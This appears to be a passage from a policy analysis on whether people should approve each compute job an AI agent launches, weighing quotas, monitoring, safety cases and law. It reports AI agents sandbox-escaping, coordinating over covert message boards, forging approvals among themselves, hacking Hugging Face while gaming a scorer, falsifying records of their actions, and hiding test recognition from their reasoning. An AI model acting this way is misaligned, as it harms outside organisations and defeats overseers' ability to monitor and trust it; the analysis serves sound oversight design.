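A larger budget would not have helped the first two agents, because they didn't use the one they had. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults. The third agent ran out of money, but it had spent most of it before it tested anything at scale. With $30,000, it might have had plenty left for those tests, or might have tried ten times as many ideas.

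Releasing the budget in instalments would solve part of the problem. If the third agent had received $500 a day, it couldn't have used up its whole budget on the third day. A person could review the plan before releasing each new instalment. Three half-hour reviews at the reviewer's rate of $300 an hour would cost $450, which is 15% of a $3,000 budget but only 1.5% of a $30,000 one.

The instalments have to be a hard limit rather than an instruction, because the agents in these tests acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then ignored them as the days went by.

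An automated reviewer could judge whether an experiment is worth running, but its accuracy is unknown. The first two agents' AI reviewer never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. The agents also responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats, so even accurate criticism did little good when the reviewer could not withhold money.

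The evidence is limited to two papers and five runs, including two early trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers also had no access to Anthropic's strongest model, and companies have released better models since. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate without help on tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. An argument against large budgets could be out of date within a year if it is based on Opus 4.8.

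Not every kind of research needs much judgement from the agent. Autoresearch needs little, because testing a bad idea takes only five minutes and the agent uses the score to decide whether to keep it. In a two-day run, Karpathy's agent made 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to a guide by the software company Verdent. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The other 680 experiments would have cost about $133 in rented compute. When results can be scored cheaply and reliably, a company can reasonably give agents a large budget today. It would do better to start with a small budget for open-ended questions and increase it as the agent's record improves.

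Per-job approval would have done little to prevent the first two agents' mistakes. Their most damaging decisions were to drop an idea, which doesn't require submitting a job. A reviewer would have seen only a series of small, sensible-looking tests, because the agents never requested the larger experiment. To catch such mistakes, a company would have to make agents report when they drop an idea and what evidence they have against it.

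## What approval of each job prevents and what it misses

A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is more worrying than one with poor judgement because it could competently spend its budget on something the company would never have agreed to. People who want to keep per-job approval for safety reasons argue that an agent with a standing quota already has compute and doesn't need to steal it. They add that approval makes a person look at each job's stated purpose before it starts, so a company that drops approval loses that chance to notice something wrong. Each step of this argument is partly right.

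### Compute an agent doesn't have to steal

A standing quota of $1,000 a day buys about 425 chip-hours at the March 2026 rental price, or roughly 18 chips running around the clock. A misaligned agent could use some of this compute to look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring, or to prepare training data that would give a later model the same unintended aims. The scheduler's records would show only ordinary spending within the limit.

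Small jobs are mostly harmless on their own. Nobody can train a frontier model on 18 chips, and a typical six-minute test affects only its own files. But if 1,000 agents each diverted 5% of an 18-chip quota to a shared purpose, they would have about 7.8 million chip-hours a year, a quarter of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Until this summer, it would have seemed far-fetched that agents meant to work separately could organise anything like this.

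But approving a job also gives the agent legitimate access to compute. To divert 5% of that compute, the agent could make each approved five-hour run last 15 minutes longer, and no reviewer would find that odd. Approval makes it harder to run a separate job for a hidden purpose, but it does little to stop an agent from pursuing one within a job that also does what the agent promised.

### What a stated purpose is worth

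An agent can also lie about what a job is for. It can call any job a test of the duplicates filter, and a reviewer with five minutes will probably believe it if the code looks about right.

Even a false statement is useful, though, because software can compare it with what the job does. If an agent states that a test needs no network access and the job then tries to open a connection, the mismatch is a good reason to stop the job. A company can keep this benefit with almost no delay by requiring a stated purpose for every job without requiring anyone to approve it. It would lose a reviewer's ability to notice strange requests, such as a request to read last month's security alerts for a project on duplicate text. An automated check could flag such a request too, but only if it had enough information about the project.

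### What a tired reviewer adds to an automated check

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and the automated check blocked 89%. A company that had to choose one would choose the check, but it can use both. At these rates, the check alone misses 110 of 1,000 dangerous commands. Adding a human reviewer lowers that to about 95 if the two make unrelated mistakes, and a reviewer who caught half would lower it to 55. The reviewer adds less if the same persuasive descriptions fool both.

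Software can also monitor everything an agent does during a job, while a person approving the job looks only once. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents, though it is neither practical nor socially acceptable for human staff.

Lermen doubts that companies can rely on automated oversight. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but models don't always put their reasoning there. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen also thinks the plan is circular, because an automated overseer must itself be trustworthy and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. These problems are the best reason to keep some human judgement in the process, but a weaker reason to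 have people review 60,000 job requests a day, most of which they would approve after reading an AI-written summary.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that the company had chosen to run, and the harm came from what the agents did inside that job. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the run as routine testing, in sandboxes that should have kept the agents off the internet and away from one another.

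The trouble had begun in May, during training. Some agents had tasks that required files from the internet, which they weren't allowed to access. They found that a shared service for installing software could also hold messages, and they used it to ask one another for help. Later they found ways to get online through the same service. People at OpenAI saw parts of this and had several chances to stop it.

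| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The team's observations did not lead to an early response |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network, traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
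| 7 July | A rebuilt service with the known weaknesses closed | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |

The decision to resume on 7 July was in effect an approval, and OpenAI had much more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer reading an ordinary job request. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or realize how much the agents were communicating. Requiring approval would have helped only if the approver had known what the other team saw in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

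By the next day, agents had built a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined it.

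The agents broke into another company's servers while trying to cheat on the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the information could not have raised their scores.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside investigation largely to the week of 7–13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from its scope. The account of the earlier decisions therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

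### What a reviewer could have caught in July

A careful review before launch might have caught that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that some of those were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer with the results of past runs could have asked what agents would do when they got stuck, but might have kept the tasks anyway, since a test of new models should include problems that old ones couldn't solve.

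A reviewer could also have asked whether anyone was monitoring the models. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Its later replay suggests that monitors would have given early warning. OpenAI had deliberately left the other safeguards off to measure everything the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. A reviewer would probably have accepted the missing safeguards as part of the test's design, but might have insisted on the monitors.

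These are questions about how to design and supervise an evaluation, and one review could have settled them for the whole series. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. Reviewing 20,000 of them for five minutes each would have taken almost 1,700 hours, and reviewers would have asked the same questions every time.

The incident also exposed a weakness in approval. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. If agents receive approvals as text that other agents can write, they may accept a forged one. The company should record approvals somewhere agents can't write to and have the scheduler enforce them.

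Even approval of each job fails if agents control the cluster. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster that OpenAI used for research. Early the next day, responders shut down six pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs software) that models had created. No approval rule would have stopped the models from creating these pods, because an agent with administrator access can start work without asking.

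### A training run in September and Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's monitoring quickly caught the model that reached the open internet during training in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Again, the company had started the job for its own purposes, and the unwanted behaviour happened during it. To prevent this, a person approving the run would have had to notice a mistake in the network settings. A program that tries to reach the internet from the sandbox before launch would find such a mistake more reliably.

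A person who approves a training run at the start also cannot judge behaviour that the model develops later in the run. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated with one another without permission.

Three of Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The tests were meant to assess the models' hacking skills, but not on real targets. An approver who read only the stated purpose, a cybersecurity evaluation, would have had no reason to refuse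 the tests.

The table compares the faults behind the three sets of incidents.

| Fault | Could a reviewer see it in the request? | More promising safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors not running | Yes, if the request lists them | Block such jobs unless monitors are on |
| Tasks with no solution | Only with past results | Review the evaluation's design once |
| Wrong network settings | Rarely | Test the settings automatically |
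| Unknown flaw in shared software | No | Monitor the job and limit what it can reach |
| Separate agents joining forces | No | Monitor across jobs |
| Behaviour that changes in training | No | Monitor throughout the run |

These cases are a biased sample. The companies were testing dangerous skills in jobs they had chosen to run, so incidents were most likely to occur in authorised jobs. If an agent had used a standing quota to start a harmful job, the company might not have noticed, and if a reviewer had refused such a job, there would have been no incident to report. The cases do show that authorising a job gives little protection against what an agent does once the job is running, but they don't prove that approval is useless.

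### Approving a job and supervising it

The agents on the July message board were active for about five days. A reviewer who approves a job before it starts sees none of that activity. Supervision while the job runs covers the whole period, but it works only if somebody is willing to stop the job when the evidence is unclear.

That was missing on 27 June, when staff had an alert but the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rules, its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered. Per-job approval already has a default of this kind, since a job doesn't start until somebody agrees. The new rules apply a similar default to running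 jobs, without requiring a person to approve thousands of harmless ones.

If OpenAI meets both targets, a dangerous job could still run for an hour after the first sign of trouble. That delay would have been short enough in July, when agents needed more than a day to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, but it might be too long for agents that could do the same in an afternoon.

Supervision also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they examined had falsified some records of their own actions. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small tests that seemed meant to fool the scorer rather than people, and the steps an agent took to set up the trick remained visible. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more extensive falsification.

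The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The analysis used around $400,000 worth of model time over six days, which OpenAI provided free. A company can't investigate every suspicious job this way, and stopping a job early is much cheaper than reconstructing afterwards what 700 agents did.

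### What the companies paused and how they restarted it

The incidents led both companies to tighten control, at least for a time. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation completely. It also required all work in its research containers to run inside small virtual machines, and initially cut off that work's outgoing network access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

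OpenAI restored models one workload at a time, under restrictions on networks, prompts and monitoring and subject to review. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet directly, and other research gets live access to web pages only case by case. This process is the closest to human approval of experiments that OpenAI has publicly described, but one workload, such as a particular evaluation, can include many jobs. The company also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart.

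OpenAI had treated one long-running model similarly before it disclosed the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access after seeing failures that its tests had not covered. It built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access.

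By August, OpenAI had gone beyond the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It began that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The reasons for the hold included the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that testing more capable models inside the company is itself becoming riskier.

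After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, Press Trust of India reports. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI says its response brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. So a company under competitive pressure will sometimes slow down, although much of the compute moved to other work. But these measures applied to whole categories of work, such as cyber evaluations or training of the newest models. A single decision can stop or restart a category that contains thousands of jobs. Neither company is known to have responded by making people approve each job.

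OpenAI's monitoring rule also depends on what the model can do rather than on how many chips the job uses, so it can cover a six-minute test as well as a week-long run. The rule now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever an Astra-class model uses tools for any purpose.

### Safety cases before large training runs

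In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and describes them as arguments for deploying a system. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument before the system exists. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development.

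For a run that trains agents to use software, the main claim might be that the agents can't harm anyone outside the company. The company would support it with narrower claims, for example that the agents can't reach the internet, that they can't contact one another, and that staff would stop the run in time if either claim proved false. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out of the sandbox.

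A safety case for the July evaluation would have had to include the claim that the agents were isolated from one another. Anyone looking for evidence of that might have heard from the team that had seen the message board in May. The method's greatest advantage over a quick approval seems to be that somebody has to look for information that others in the company already have. But a safety case would not have revealed the flaws the agents exploited, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound, and would have cited those tests as evidence.

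Safety cases are too expensive for small jobs. A safety case that takes five people two weeks at $300 an hour each costs $120,000. A run as large as the one behind Llama 3.1 would cost about $73 million at the March rental price, so the safety case would add less than 0.2%. For a confirmation run in the duplicates project, the safety case would cost 33 times as much as the compute.

A company could instead write one safety case for a class of jobs, such as those that use at most 64 chips, have no network access and run under a monitor. If agents submit 60,000 such jobs a day for a month, the safety case costs about seven cents per job, compared with $25 for a five-minute review. People would then approve the conditions under which agents may act freely, and would have to review the case again whenever a new model or a security flaw made the old evidence doubtful.

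### What the law requires

No major AI law in force in California, New York or the European Union requires a person to approve each internal experiment.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It lets developers decide who approves each job. New York's RAISE Act, which also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

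The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign the code must also assign responsibility for managing these risks, but it doesn't require a human to approve individual experiments.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. That concern fits the July incident quite well, but assessing such a risk is very different from approving every job.

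The Californian act could still make approval binding indirectly, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework that a person would approve every training run above a certain size, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking that promise. That is small next to the $200 million a year a company gained by dropping approval in the earlier two-by-two game, though many violations could add up. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise little. A company could safely commit to approving a few dozen large runs a year, but its lawyers would probably object to a promise covering 60,000 jobs a day.
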